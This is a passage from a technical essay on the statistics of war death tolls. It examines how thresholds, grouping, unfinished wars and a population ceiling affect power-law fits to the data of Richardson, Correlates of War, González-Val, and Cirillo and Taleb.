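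He sorted the quarrels by magnitude, the base-10 logarithm of the number of deaths, so a quarrel with 100 dead has a magnitude of 2. Each class is one unit wide and centred on a whole number. Class 0 holds quarrels with one to three dead, class 3 holds those with about 316 to 3,162, and class 7 holds only the two world wars. Wide classes suit poor data because a historian can usually estimate a quarrel's magnitude to within half a unit even when the death toll is uncertain.

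Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, credit Richardson with two power laws, one with an alpha of about 2.4 for events from murders up to about 1,000 deaths, and one with an alpha of about 1.5 for larger events. The break may reflect a real change in the pattern of violence, but it is also suspiciously close to a change in Richardson's sources. His list of wars begins at magnitude 2.5, as does the archived version, *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels, 1809-1949* (1984). Class 3 is therefore the first he could fill from histories, and 1,000 deaths is the middle of that class. On a graph with one point per class, a change of source between classes 2 and 3 would look like a change of slope at about 1,000 deaths.

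The steeper exponent also depends on little data. In a power law the number of events falls by a factor of 10^(alpha − 1) from one class to the next, so any two classes determine an alpha. Hayes gives 9.7 million deaths for class 0, which at one to three deaths each means between 3.2 and 9.7 million quarrels. The list of wars has 315 entries, nine of them in classes 6 and 7, so class 3 can hold at most 306. If it holds at least half that many, a straight line from class 0 to class 3 has an alpha between 2.3 and 2.6, regardless of the counts in classes 1 and 2. Richardson's 2.4 is about what the murders and small wars alone would give, so it is weak evidence about riots and raids. A line from the murders to the world wars would give an alpha of about 1.9, which may be why Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, credit him with an exponent of about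 2.

The exponent for wars is better supported. If 315 wars followed a power law with an alpha of 1.5 from magnitude 2.5 upward, we would expect 6.8 of them in class 6 and 3.2 above it. Richardson found seven in class 6 and two above it.

### What a test on grouped data can recover

*Power-Law Distributions in Binned Empirical Data* (Virkar and Clauset, 2014) adapts the 2009 method to data that exist only as counts in classes. The analyst picks the alpha that makes the counts most probable, tries the class edges as cutoffs, and measures the KS distance only at those edges. The analyst also groups the synthetic datasets into the same classes before refitting them, so the p-value accounts for the grouping. For classes of equal logarithmic width, the formula for alpha is the one Lin and Newberry use, but the method can also handle uneven classes.

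Virkar and Clauset did not apply the method to Richardson's wars, but their formula for the standard error can be used to estimate how much precision he lost by grouping them. With 315 wars and an alpha of 1.5, the standard error is 0.030, compared with 0.028 if every toll were known exactly. Missing about a tenth of the wars would have reduced precision by the same amount. The loss is small because a low alpha spreads the wars over many classes. When alpha is above 3, grouping by powers of ten can require nearly eight times as many events as grouping by powers of two for the same precision.

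The shape of the distribution is much harder to recover from grouped data. Virkar and Clauset grouped 19,302 Californian earthquakes into bins by powers of ten and got a p-value of 0.18, although the ungrouped data had failed the test with a p-value of 0.00. They conclude that grouping hid a real departure from the power law. Lin and Newberry also found that the earthquakes passed in very wide bins, but they attribute this to the bins removing the effect of rounded magnitudes. Wide bins do both, and a p-value alone can't show which effect produced the pass.

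Grouping also makes it harder to rule out the lognormal. When Virkar and Clauset simulated data from a true power law, they needed about 20,000 events before the comparison reliably favoured the power law over the lognormal. Richardson's 315 wars fall into five classes, so they are enough to estimate alpha but not to determine whether the distribution is a power law.

### What the Correlates of War project counts

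The political scientist J. David Singer began the Correlates of War project at the University of Michigan in the 1960s. Its definition of war is much narrower than Richardson's. According to *War size distribution* (González-Val, 2015), a war requires sustained combat between organised armed forces and at least 1,000 battle-related deaths of combatants within a twelve-month period. A state counts as a participant if it commits 1,000 troops or suffers 100 battle deaths. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* gives the same death threshold without the time limit. This difference determines whether the threshold can distort a fit.

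Battle-death counts exclude civilians, which can greatly reduce a war's recorded size. Fagan and colleagues cite the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China as an extreme case. The most common estimate of the dead is about 20 million, while the Correlates of War lists 111,025 battle deaths for the second phase and an unknown number for the first. Richardson's list puts it among wars with half a million to two million dead. Clauset, Walter and colleagues accept the narrower count because compilers can establish military deaths more reliably than civilian ones.

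Compilers must also decide where one war ends and another begins. Fagan and colleagues ask whether the fronts of the Second World War should be separate wars, and whether the two world wars were peaks in a single conflict. Such choices have a fairly small effect on alpha. Clauset's fit uses 51 wars, and if the compilers had divided the Second World War into four equal wars, alpha would have fallen from 1.53 to 1.47, less than one standard error. The tail would look slightly heavier because four very large wars would replace one even larger war.

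### Why a floor on total deaths leaves alpha unchanged

Suppose that war sizes follow a power law above x_min and that a dataset leaves out every war with fewer than f deaths, where f is larger than x_min. The chance that a war in the dataset reaches size x is the chance that any war reaches x, divided by the chance that it reaches f:

P(x) / P(f) = (x / x_min)^(−(alpha − 1)) / (f / x_min)^(−(alpha − 1)) = (x / f)^(−(alpha − 1)).

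The x_min terms cancel, leaving a power law with the same alpha that starts at f. The analyst can use any floor without knowing where the original power law began.

If the analyst's cutoff is at or above the 1,000-death floor, no wars above the cutoff are missing, so the estimate of alpha and the KS distance are identical to those from a complete record.

The floor reduces precision because it leaves fewer events. With an alpha of 1.53, raising the floor from 1,000 to 10,000 deaths keeps 30% of the wars and makes the standard error 1.8 times as large.

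### Why a floor on deaths per year can distort it

The proof requires the threshold to apply to the same quantity that is being fitted. A threshold of 1,000 deaths in twelve months applies to a war's intensity, but the analyst fits total deaths. A war that kills 3,000 soldiers over four years, at a steady 750 a year, is therefore left out of the record, although a war that kills the same number in one year is included.

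Suppose war sizes follow a power law with exponent alpha, and let g(x) be the share of wars with x total deaths that are recorded because they had at least 1,000 deaths in one year. The recorded sizes then have a density proportional to x^(−alpha) × g(x). If g were constant, they would follow the same power law. But g rises with x, because a large war can last many years and still have 1,000 deaths in one of them, so the record omits small wars more often than large ones.

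For example, if wars last one, two, four or eight years with equal probability and deaths occur at a steady rate within each war, the record contains a quarter of the wars with 1,000 to 2,000 deaths, half of those with 2,000 to 4,000, three quarters of those with 4,000 to 8,000, and all the larger ones. If the true alpha is 1.53, a fit that starts at 1,000 deaths would give an alpha of 1.38 in a large sample. The KS distance would be about 0.12, above the critical value of about 0.10 for 95 wars at the recipe's threshold. The test would therefore reject the true power law more often than not, and an analyst who kept the fit would overestimate the chance of very large wars.

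An analyst can avoid both errors by raising the cutoff. A war that lasts at most T years and kills at least 1,000 × T combatants must have killed at least 1,000 in some twelve-month period, since otherwise the total would be smaller. The longest interstate war that Clauset, Walter and colleagues report lasted 11 years. If none lasted longer, the twelve-month rule cannot have excluded any interstate war with 11,000 or more deaths, so above that size it has the same effect as a minimum on total deaths.

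By the same argument, the inclusion rule would not exclude any war above Clauset's cutoff of 7,061 deaths that lasted up to seven years. Of the wars in the list, 79% ended within two years of their onset, although the rule itself favours short wars. If the same power law extended down to 1,000 deaths, the 51 wars above the cutoff would imply about 144 in all, but the list has 95. Long, low-intensity wars that the rule excluded may account for some of the shortfall. Historians may have overlooked other wars, or small wars may not follow the same law.

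Civil wars are more prone to this problem. The longest since 1946 had lasted at least 63 years by 2008, so only a cutoff of 63,000 deaths or more would avoid it for all of them. An insurgency that killed 900 combatants a year for 20 years would cause 18,000 deaths but be left out of the record.

### The fits

In 2009, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman fitted a power law to 115 wars from 1816 to 1980 and obtained an alpha of 1.7 and a p-value of 0.20. Their comparison with the lognormal was inconclusive. González-Val points out that the 2009 fit used battle deaths per 10,000 inhabitants of the countries fighting each war, whereas later studies mostly use the number of deaths.

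*Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) fitted power laws to all types of war in the Correlates of War data but reported no goodness-of-fit test. González-Val fitted power laws to the 447 wars that involved at least one state (95 interstate, 190 civil, and 162 colonial and imperial).

| Study | Wars | Measure of size | Cutoff | Alpha | p |
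|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset, Shalizi and Newman | 115 | deaths per 10,000 people | – | 1.7 | 0.20 |
| Clauset | 95 interstate | battle deaths | 7,061 | 1.53 ± 0.07 | 0.78 |
| González-Val | 447, all involving states | battle deaths | 9,540 | 1.74 ± 0.11 | 0.18 |
| González-Val | the same 447 | deaths per 1,000 people | 0.60 | 1.90 ± 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | 662 entries, all types | battle deaths | 3,000 | 1.63 ± 0.03 | – |

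None of these fits rejects the power law. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) summarises the work on whole wars similarly, giving exponents of about 1.5 to 1.7 and p-values of around 0.5. But the comparison with the lognormal was also inconclusive in both of González-Val's fits, and Clauset's high p-value comes from only 51 wars, too small a sample for the test to reject a distribution often.

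Dividing deaths by population, like the twelve-month rule, means that the 1,000-death minimum applies to a different quantity from the one being fitted. González-Val's cutoff of 0.60 deaths per thousand people amounts to fewer than 1,000 deaths when the countries involved have a combined population below about 1.7 million. A war between such small countries could therefore pass the cutoff but have too few deaths to be included in the data. This probably affects few wars.

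Chatterjee and Chakrabarti's table gives a count of 662 entries, but González-Val's 447 wars and the 62 between non-state groups that he left out total only 509. Some wars may appear more than once. Duplicates would make the standard error too small, and the standard error here, 0.03, is the smallest in the table.

Hjort (2018), a statistician, checked Clauset's power-law tail in a post for the University of Oslo. He fitted a more flexible distribution with one extra parameter, which is zero if the tail is an exact power law and bends the tail otherwise. The estimate was 0.072, not significantly different from zero. Clauset resampled the wars and refitted the model many times to measure the uncertainty in the exponent, alpha. His other robustness checks, such as changing the definition of a large war, concern whether large wars have become rarer, not the value of alpha.

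Compilers would have to get the tolls of roughly seven of the 51 wars wrong in the same direction to produce a rejection. One wrong toll moves the cumulative curve by at most 1/51, or about 0.02, and the test rejects at a distance of about 0.14.

### Fits by year

González-Val also fitted power laws separately to each year from 1989 to 2010, using data from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish project that records conflicts with at least 25 battle-related deaths a year. Each year had 30 to 53 conflicts. The test rejected the power law in 8 of the 22 years, more than the two or so expected by chance.

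Here the floor and the fit use the same quantity, deaths in one year, so the proof applies and the floor cannot have caused the rejections. The verdict does depend heavily on the cutoff that the recipe chose:

| Cutoff chosen (deaths in the year) | Years | Years rejected | Range of alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7 | 6 | 1.42 to 1.52 |
| 53 to 97 | 4 | 2 | 1.54 to 1.74 |
| 175 or more | 11 | 0 | 1.83 to 4.71 |

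González-Val writes that the exponents fluctuate between 2 and 2.5, but his results range from 1.42 to 4.71. In years with a high cutoff, the standard errors imply that the tail contained about 5 to 20 conflicts, so passing the test is very weak evidence for a power law. The alpha of 4.71, for 2005, is estimated from about five conflicts.

Rejections at a cutoff of 25 may be correct, since conflicts with a few dozen deaths need not follow the same law as large ones. The data also show a sign of heaping, as the smallest toll in each of the 22 years is exactly 25. A power law with an alpha of 1.45 that starts there puts only about 1.8% of conflicts on that number, so in a typical year with 39 conflicts the chance that any of them has exactly 25 deaths is about one half. If the years were independent, the probability of this happening in all 22 would be below one in a million. The same conflicts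 often recur from year to year, which makes the run less surprising, but it still suggests that compilers enter 25 when they know only that a conflict passed the threshold.

A heap at 25 would lie exactly on the cutoff, where heaping distorts the test most, so seven surplus conflicts there would be enough to make the test reject in a year with 39 conflicts. Published summary statistics cannot show whether there were that many, but someone with the data could check by counting the entries at 25.

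### Escalation and the size of wars

All these fits describe final death totals. Clauset, Walter and colleagues studied how the totals build up by dividing each year's battle deaths by the previous year's, for civil and interstate wars from 1946 to 2008. The large ratios follow a power law with an alpha of about 2 (p = 0.31), and a tenfold increase in deaths is about as likely as a tenfold decrease.

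They then simulated wars by drawing a first year, a duration and a series of these ratios. The simulated civil wars had the same distribution of sizes as the real ones. With more intense fighting, the model also reproduced the sizes of interstate wars over the past 200 years. Versions without escalation did not produce large enough wars. The model offers a mechanism for Clauset's exponent of 1.53, but it is not independent evidence for an exact power law, because they built it to match the same list of wars.

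González-Val explains that conflict sizes follow a lognormal distribution if they grow by repeated multiplication by random ratios, and a power law if there is also a lower limit on size. This small difference in mechanism helps to explain why the two distributions are so rarely distinguishable in the data.

González-Val also found that deaths grew more slowly in conflicts that were already large, which he took as evidence that conflicts tend to return to an average size. Part of this pattern may come from the minimum death count for inclusion in the data, to which Clauset, Walter and colleagues attribute the apparent escalation of small conflicts. They still found a slight tendency for very large civil wars to de-escalate, but no such tendency for interstate wars. Pooling the two kinds of war therefore mixes two distributions, and with a large enough pool, a test could correctly reject a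 single power law. As expected, p is lower for González-Val's pool (0.18) than for interstate wars alone (0.78), but the two fits also differ in sample size and cutoff.

### If the distribution changed over time

A single power law can also be the wrong model if the distribution of war sizes changed over time, and several researchers argue that wars became smaller after 1945 or some other date. Hjort searched Clauset's 51 large wars for the date that best divides them and found 1965, at the start of a new phase of the Vietnam War. Alpha was 1.45 for the 37 earlier wars and 1.93 for the 14 later ones, and the difference had a p-value of 0.007. That p-value is too low, because Hjort chose the date at which the two groups differ most. Of his two more general checks, which allow for the search, one did not reach significance and the other gave a p-value of 0.06.

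Fagan and colleagues used a method that does not assume a power law and allows several changes. They found changes in the early to mid-nineteenth century, around the world wars, and near the end of the Cold War. Clauset finds that the record is still compatible with no change.

The goodness-of-fit test would be unlikely to detect a real change in the distribution. If 37 wars came from a power law with an alpha of 1.45 and 14 from one with an alpha of 1.93, the mixture would differ from the best single power law by a KS distance of only 0.02. The test would need about 2,200 wars to reject a single power law over a difference that small. The high p-value for interstate wars is therefore not evidence against a change, and a rejection might reflect a real change over time rather than a fault in the data.

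### Wars still being fought

Some wars may still be under way when compilers publish a list. Dropping an unfinished event or recording its interim toll as final can make the estimate of alpha too high, as the five clashes showed.

The maximum likelihood method can avoid both errors by using exactly what is known. A finished war contributes the density at its size, and an unfinished one contributes the probability of reaching at least its present size. Let d be the number of finished wars and x_i the latest toll of each war, finished or not. Leaving out terms that do not depend on alpha, the logarithm of the likelihood is

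d × ln(alpha − 1) − (alpha − 1) × (sum of ln(x_i / x_min) over all wars).

A finished war adds both a ln(alpha − 1) and its own logarithm, while an unfinished war adds only the logarithm. Setting the derivative to zero gives

alpha = 1 + d / (sum of ln(x_i / x_min)).

This formula is the ordinary one, except that the numerator counts only finished wars. For example, five wars might have killed 10,000, 12,000, 15,000, 25,000 and 80,000 people, a thousand times the tolls of the five clashes. With a cutoff of 10,000, the logarithms still add up to 3.58, so alpha is again 2.40 if all five wars have ended. If the largest is ongoing, alpha is 1 + 4/3.58, or 2.12, with a standard error of 0.56.

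The ordinary formula would give the corrected estimate if the last war ended with about 196,000 deaths, but it does not predict that total. Under a power law with an alpha of 2.12, a war that has reached 80,000 deaths has an even chance of ending below about 149,000 and a 5% chance of passing about 1.2 million. The simulations by Clauset, Walter and colleagues also gave very wide ranges for the final sizes of civil wars that were unfinished in 2008.

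The correction assumes that an unfinished war is like any other war that has killed at least as many people. This assumption fails if wars still under way at publication are unusual, for example because they are escalating faster than others with the same toll. Long wars are also not necessarily deadly. The conflict between Ethiopia's government and the Oromo Liberation Front had lasted 25 years by 2008 and killed an estimated 650 people.

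Correcting for unfinished wars would make very little difference to the estimate for the interstate list. Adding one unfinished war with 100,000 deaths to Clauset's 51 wars would lower alpha by about 0.014, a fifth of its standard error. The correction matters more for lists with many unfinished conflicts, such as those of recent civil wars, where the unfinished ones can include some of the largest.

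## Two thousand years of wars with a floor and a ceiling on deaths

The Correlates of War list of interstate wars covers less than two centuries. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, went back two thousand years. They list 565 conflicts that each caused more than 3,000 casualties, counting both soldiers and civilians. The list runs from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in 60–61 AD to the war against Islamic State, ongoing in 2015. They also treat the world's population as a ceiling on deaths, which most fits to war data leave out.

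### How the list was compiled

Cirillo and Taleb took the tolls from an encyclopedia of wars, the website Necrometrics and several books. Where historians disagree, the list has a lowest, a middle and a highest estimate, such as 8, 13 and 36 million deaths for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China. Historians long inferred the fall in China's population from tax censuses, but part of the recorded fall may only mean that fewer officials were left to count people. Some tolls cover only soldiers, while the figure for the siege of Jerusalem includes deaths from famine. The list also includes the violence of Stalin's and Mao's regimes.

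The floor of 3,000 total deaths does not affect the main fit, which starts at 25,000 deaths. But the record is far from complete above the floor. It includes 504 conflicts since 1500, about 98 per century, and only 61 from the fifteen centuries before, about 4 per century. It includes no conflicts in the Americas before Europeans arrived.

Compilers also had to decide what counts as one conflict. Historians count the Mongol invasions as anything from 12 to 55 conflicts, according to Cirillo and Taleb's *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, a chapter for a Nobel symposium. Cirillo and Taleb therefore split long conflicts into pieces of at most 25 years, a length they admit is arbitrary. Even so, the data excerpt printed in the chapter shows China's Three Kingdoms wars, from 220 to 280, as a single event with 38 million deaths.

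### Deaths rescaled to today's population

The study analyses every death toll both as recorded and rescaled. A rescaled toll is the share of the world's population that died, multiplied by the 7.2 billion people alive in 2015. The world had about 195 million people in Boudicca's time, so the 75,000 deaths in her revolt become 2.8 million. The Second World War's 73 million become 228 million, and the Three Kingdoms wars become 1.35 billion, the largest rescaled toll in the list.

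A conflict needed 3,000 deaths to enter the list, but rescaling makes this minimum depend on the year. It becomes 111,000 for a conflict in the year 60 and stays at 3,000 for one in 2015. Cirillo and Taleb start their rescaled fit at 145,000, above both. They add that 50,000 would also give a satisfactory fit, but the list could be missing conflicts above that cutoff. When the world had fewer than 432 million people, a conflict could pass 50,000 rescaled deaths and still be too small for the list. This was still the case in 1282, when the world had 392 million people.

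The psychologist Steven Pinker used rescaled death tolls to argue that violence has declined. Cirillo and Taleb repeat Robert Epstein's objection, which asks why we should be satisfied with a merely relative decrease, and say they rescale only for comparability. A better reason to rescale here is that it gives wars in every century the same ceiling on deaths, 7.2 billion. Without rescaling, the ceiling was 195 million in Boudicca's day and 2.3 billion in the Second World War.

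Rescaling multiplies each toll by a factor between 1 and about 37, so if the exponent is the same in every period, rescaling can't change it in the far tail. It can change the shape a lot among smaller conflicts. Martelloni, Di Patti and Bardi (2018) studied another catalogue, for 1400 to 2000, in *Pattern Analysis of World Conflicts over the past 600 years*. A lognormal fitted recorded deaths best, and a power law fitted deaths divided by world population. Their slopes imply an alpha of 2.12 for the largest recorded wars and 1.89 for the rescaled ones, and the mean is infinite when alpha is 2 or less. This is weak evidence for either distribution, because they fitted curves to the cumulative plot and judged them by R-squared, and the two slopes cover different ranges.

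### The estimated tail

Cirillo and Taleb fit a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model in extreme value theory for sizes above a high threshold. The chance that a conflict passes the threshold by at least w deaths is

(1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the weight of the tail. When w is large, this is a power law with a tail index of 1/ξ, so alpha is 1 + 1/ξ.

| Data | Threshold | ξ | Alpha |
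|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded deaths | 25,000 | 1.50 ± 0.12 | 1.67 |
| Rescaled deaths | 145,000 | 1.59 ± 0.13 | 1.63 |

The threshold of 25,000 keeps 331 of the 565 conflicts. For recorded deaths in conflicts since 1500 alone, ξ is 1.41, which makes alpha 1.71. All these values imply an infinite mean if deaths have no upper limit.

A goodness-of-fit test gave a p-value of 0.37, but it tested the generalised Pareto distribution, which is a pure power law only far above the threshold. With the estimates for recorded deaths, the distribution behaves like a power law in the toll plus about 35,000. If that curve is right, fitting a pure power law from 25,000 deaths upward would give an alpha of about 1.48 and a KS distance of about 0.08. The critical value for 331 conflicts is 0.06, so the test would probably reject the pure power law. The fitting procedure would have to raise the cutoff and discard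 many conflicts to reach the range where alpha is 1.67.

### Resampling an unreliable record

Cirillo and Taleb checked the estimate in three ways:

- They made 100,000 copies of the data, each with up to 10% of the conflicts above 25,000 deaths removed at random. In more than 99% of them ξ stayed above 1.
- They drew another 100,000 samples with replacement, so that some conflicts appeared several times and others not at all. Fewer than 0.5% gave a ξ of 1 or less.
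- They replaced each toll with a random number between its lowest and highest estimates. This changed only the later decimals of ξ.

They conclude that the results would hold even if a third of the data were missing. That is far more than the 10% they removed, although sampling with replacement leaves out about 37% of the conflicts on average.

The gaps in a real record aren't random, however. Small ancient wars are more likely to be missing than large ones, which lowers alpha. As expected, the estimate is lower for the whole period (1.67) than for the years since 1500 (1.71), but the difference is smaller than one standard error (about 0.05). The third check is similarly limited, because it covers disagreement among historians and would miss an exaggeration that all of them copied from the same chronicle.

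### What a ceiling does to a power law

Let x_max be the ceiling of an upper-truncated power law, and q the chance that an ordinary power law would exceed it:

q = (x_max / x_min)^(−(alpha − 1)).

The truncated law spreads that probability over the sizes below the ceiling, so its density is the ordinary one divided by 1 − q:

p(x) = ((alpha − 1) / x_min) × (x / x_min)^(−alpha) / (1 − q).

On a logarithmic graph the density is still a straight line with the same slope. The chance of reaching at least size x is different:

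P(x) = ((x / x_min)^(−(alpha − 1)) − q) / (1 − q).

This curve bends down to zero at the ceiling because it shows the chance of exceeding x, and no value can exceed the ceiling. Suppose alpha is 1.6, the cutoff is 3,000 deaths and the ceiling is 100,000. Then q is 0.12. The density at 50,000 deaths is only 14% higher than without a ceiling, but the chance of reaching 50,000 drops from 18% to 7%. An analyst who looks only at the cumulative plot could mistake the bend for a lognormal.

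To estimate alpha, the analyst maximises the logarithm of the likelihood, which is, apart from terms without alpha,

n × ln(alpha − 1) − n × ln(1 − q) − (alpha − 1) × (sum of ln(x_i / x_min)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

1/(alpha − 1) − qΛ/(1 − q) = average of ln(x_i / x_min),

where Λ is ln(x_max / x_min). Since q also depends on alpha, a computer has to solve this numerically. Corral and Deluca give the standard error as

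(1/√n) × [1/(alpha − 1)² − qΛ²/(1 − q)²]^(−1/2).

For the five clashes, the ordinary formula gave an alpha of 2.40 with a standard error of 0.62. If no clash could have killed more than 100 people, alpha is 2.08 with a standard error of 0.78, so the tail is heavier and the estimate is less certain.

The correction can be much larger than this. Maschberger and Kroupa (2008), in *Estimators for the exponent and upper limit, and goodness-of-fit tests*, estimated the exponent for the 29 most massive stars in the cluster R136. The estimate was 3.51 without an upper limit and 2.20 with one of about 143 times the mass of the Sun.

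The ceiling on war deaths is known, so it doesn't have to be estimated. Maximum likelihood would set it equal to the largest event in the data, which is always too low.

### The "shadow" mean

Rather than truncate the distribution, Cirillo and Taleb transform the deaths into a variable with no upper limit. If Y is a rescaled toll, L the threshold and H the world's population, the new variable is

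Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L)).

For small tolls Z is almost the same as Y. The Second World War's 228 million becomes about 232 million, and the Three Kingdoms' 1.35 billion becomes 1.50 billion. As Y approaches 7.2 billion, Z goes to infinity. Cirillo and Taleb fit the generalised Pareto distribution to Z, which gives a ξ of 1.59, and then transform the result back. Because Y can't exceed H, its mean is finite. They call it the shadow mean, because the sample average does not reveal it. The formula is

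mean = L + (H − L) × e^c × c^t × Γ(1 − t, c),

where t is the tail index 1/ξ, c is σ/(ξH) and Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function.

For conflicts above 145,000 rescaled deaths, the paper reports a shadow mean of 36.9 million, about twice the sample average of 17.7 million. With a ceiling of 9 billion people, the shadow mean rises to 40.4 million. The ratio of shadow mean to sample average falls from 2.9 at a threshold of 50,000 to 1.7 at one million. The paper prints 1.85 for the latter ratio, but its own figures give 1.66.

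The size of the shadow mean is doubtful. Putting the printed estimates into the formula gives about 30.5 million, so the published figure seems to come from slightly different parameters. The transformation also moves the impossible part of the tail into the range below the ceiling, whereas a truncated law would cut it off. A Z of 7.2 billion corresponds to 4.55 billion deaths, so every larger Z adds to the chance of a war that kills most of humanity. With the same parameters, a generalised Pareto distribution cut off at 7.2 billion has a mean of only about 21 million. Either way, the true mean is probably above the sample average, but the size of the gap depends on the probabilities of wars with billions of deaths, and no such war has occurred.

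Cirillo and Taleb also estimate that one conflict in a hundred would kill at least 26.8 million people, and one in a thousand at least 801 million. After rescaling, the one-in-a-thousand conflict would kill 4.75 billion. Without the ceiling, it would kill about 7.8 billion, more than the world's population.

### When a ceiling can cause a rejection

An analyst who fits an ordinary power law to truncated data is using the wrong model. Whether the test notices depends on how many events the ordinary law predicts above the ceiling, which is n × q. Take 565 conflicts above a floor of 3,000, a ceiling of 7.2 billion and an illustrative tail index of 0.6:

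565 × (7,200,000,000 / 3,000)^(−0.6) ≈ 0.08.

The ordinary power law predicts 0.08 conflicts above the ceiling, and the record has none, so the test finds no evidence against that law. The mean is still sensitive to the ceiling. With this tail index, it grows in proportion to the ceiling raised to the power 0.4, so halving the ceiling would cut the mean by 24%.

The study's own estimates give a similar answer. For recorded deaths, a conflict above 25,000 has about a 0.0004 chance of exceeding 7.2 billion, so the expected number among 331 conflicts is 0.14. For rescaled deaths, the expected number is about 0.6 if the same number of conflicts lies above the threshold. Even with the heavier of these two tails and no ceiling on deaths, the record would more likely than not contain no such conflict.

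Lower ceilings matter. The ceiling might be 100,000 deaths if conflicts were fought only between field armies and civilians never died. The table shows the results of fitting an ordinary power law to 565 conflicts whose true alpha is 1.60.

| Largest possible toll | Conflicts predicted above it | Alpha from the ordinary fit | KS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 69 | 1.85 | 0.058 |
| 200,000 | 45 | 1.77 | 0.046 |
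| 1 million | 17 | 1.67 | 0.025 |
| 20 million | 3 | 1.62 | 0.007 |
| 7.2 billion | 0.08 | 1.60 | 0.0004 |

The critical value at the 0.05 level is 0.046, so the test would usually reject the fit only if the ceiling were about 200,000 deaths or lower. Higher ceilings are hard to detect because the fitted curve becomes steeper, which compensates for much of the missing tail. With a ceiling of a million deaths, the fit would usually pass even though alpha would be too high by nearly three standard errors.

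The same can happen in a record of small clashes. Suppose 1,000 raids follow a power law with an alpha of 2.5 from 10 deaths upward, but the raiders attack only villages of 100 people. An ordinary power law predicts 32 raids with more than 100 deaths. Fitting one to these raids gives an alpha of about 2.69 and a KS distance of 0.026, below the critical value of 0.034, so many such records would pass the test. With 2,000 raids, most would fail.

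### Tests designed to find a ceiling

Other tests are better at detecting a ceiling. Maschberger and Kroupa compared 14 statistics on simulated data, drawing 1,000 samples from truncated power laws and counting how often each statistic rejected an untruncated one at the 0.05 level. The stabilised KS test in the table transforms the cumulative curves so that the tail counts as much as the middle. The last column is for a test that uses only the largest value and rejects the untruncated law if that value is suspiciously small. All rows are for samples of 99, so an untruncated law would put an expected 99 × q values above the ceiling.

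| Alpha | Ceiling divided by cutoff | Expected above the ceiling | KS test | Stabilised KS test | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 15 | 14.9 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 2.0 | 15 | 6.6 | 39% | 94% | 100% |
| 1.7 | 100 | 3.9 | 20% | 77% | 100% |
| 2.3 | 15 | 2.9 | 12% | 49% | 80% |
| 2.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 3% | 15% | 13% |
| 2.3 | 100 | 0.2 | 6% | 7% | 7% |

Statistical power falls almost in step with the expected number of conflicts above the ceiling. Once that number is about 1 or less, no test has power much above the 5% expected by chance. The war data are in that range, with expected numbers of 0.14 to 0.6. A dataset of recorded deaths would need about 22 times as many conflicts for the expected number to reach 3.

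The standard recipe would be worse at detecting a ceiling than the KS column suggests. Maschberger and Kroupa estimated the exponent with a formula that allows for a ceiling, so their fitted curve could not steepen to compensate for it, as an ordinary fit would. In the first row, an ordinary refit would have a KS distance of about 0.07 in a large sample, below the critical value of 0.11 for 99 events.

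A test on the largest value can't detect any other departure from a power law, so it has to be used with a general test. Corral and Deluca suggest comparing the truncated and ordinary fits with the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters. The criterion favors the truncated law if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. When the ceiling is set at the largest event, the gain is roughly the number of still larger events that the ordinary law predicts. That number exceeds 1 in more than a third of samples from a law with no ceiling, so the criterion often favors the truncated law when it is wrong.

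This criterion can mislead when applied to the war data. The fit to recorded deaths predicts 2.9 conflicts deadlier than the Second World War, and none has happened. The criterion would therefore support a ceiling at 73 million deaths, which makes no sense as a physical limit. The fit gives a probability of about 5% of seeing none, and the predicted number drops to 2.0 if ξ is one standard error lower. After rescaling, the fit predicts 1.7 conflicts larger than the Three Kingdoms wars, and the chance of seeing none is 18%. These results are at most weak evidence that the far tail is thinner than the fitted curve.

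### Objections to the dataset

In *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (Sense About Science USA, 2015), the economist Michael Spagat welcomed the new list, although he expected it to be flawed and incomplete, and he accepted the rescaling by world population. He objected mainly that Cirillo and Taleb treat two thousand years of war, from Roman formations to nuclear weapons, as the product of one stable process.

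Cirillo and Taleb write that they do not assume a single process, since wars in different centuries have different causes. But they still fit one ξ to all of them, and, as with the wars between states, a good fit to the pooled data doesn't show that the parts are alike. Spagat (2017), in *Pinker versus Taleb*, illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 250 times in 500 tosses and then, after some physical change, 35 times in 50. A test on all 550 tosses does not reject a fair coin, but a test on the last 50 does. Cirillo and Taleb's separate estimate for conflicts since 1500 is a partial check. Alpha differs by only 0.04 from the full-sample estimate, but 504 of the 565 conflicts are in both samples.

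Spagat also reported that Cirillo and Taleb had refused to share the data. He thought their methods fairly robust to errors but wanted to see the list before trusting the findings. He was also unsure what they meant by "casualties", which normally includes the wounded, but took it to mean deaths. Without the list, nobody else can count how many tolls are round numbers, see where the long conflicts were split, or run the standard recipe on it. Cirillo and Taleb (2016) continued the argument in the magazine Significance with *What are the chances of war?*, a response to Spagat's column in *Ask a statistician*.

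*Statistics of War Casualties* (Mokhov, 2019), a bachelor's thesis that Cirillo supervised at Delft, partly replicates the original study using its own list of wars from 768 to 2019. Above 70,000 deaths, it estimates a ξ of 1.3, or an alpha of 1.77, which is about two standard errors above the original study's 1.67. An alpha of 1.77 still implies an infinite mean if there is no ceiling on deaths. Mokhov chose the threshold by lowering it until the parameter estimates were no longer significantly different from zero. That rule finds where the estimates become too noisy to use, which may not be where the power law begins.

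## Single clashes in conflicts since 1989

Lists of wars are so short that the test can seldom reject a fit. Databases of single clashes can have more than 100,000 entries, so even small faults in the record can lead to a rejection. People who compile these databases also make many more decisions than people who list wars, such as whether three days of fighting are one clash or three, and what number to enter when a newspaper reports "dozens" of dead.

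The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, the source of González-Val's yearly totals, also publishes the Georeferenced Event Dataset, which lists the date, place and death toll of single incidents. The 2026 edition covers the whole world from 1989 to 2025.

### How coders turn reports into events

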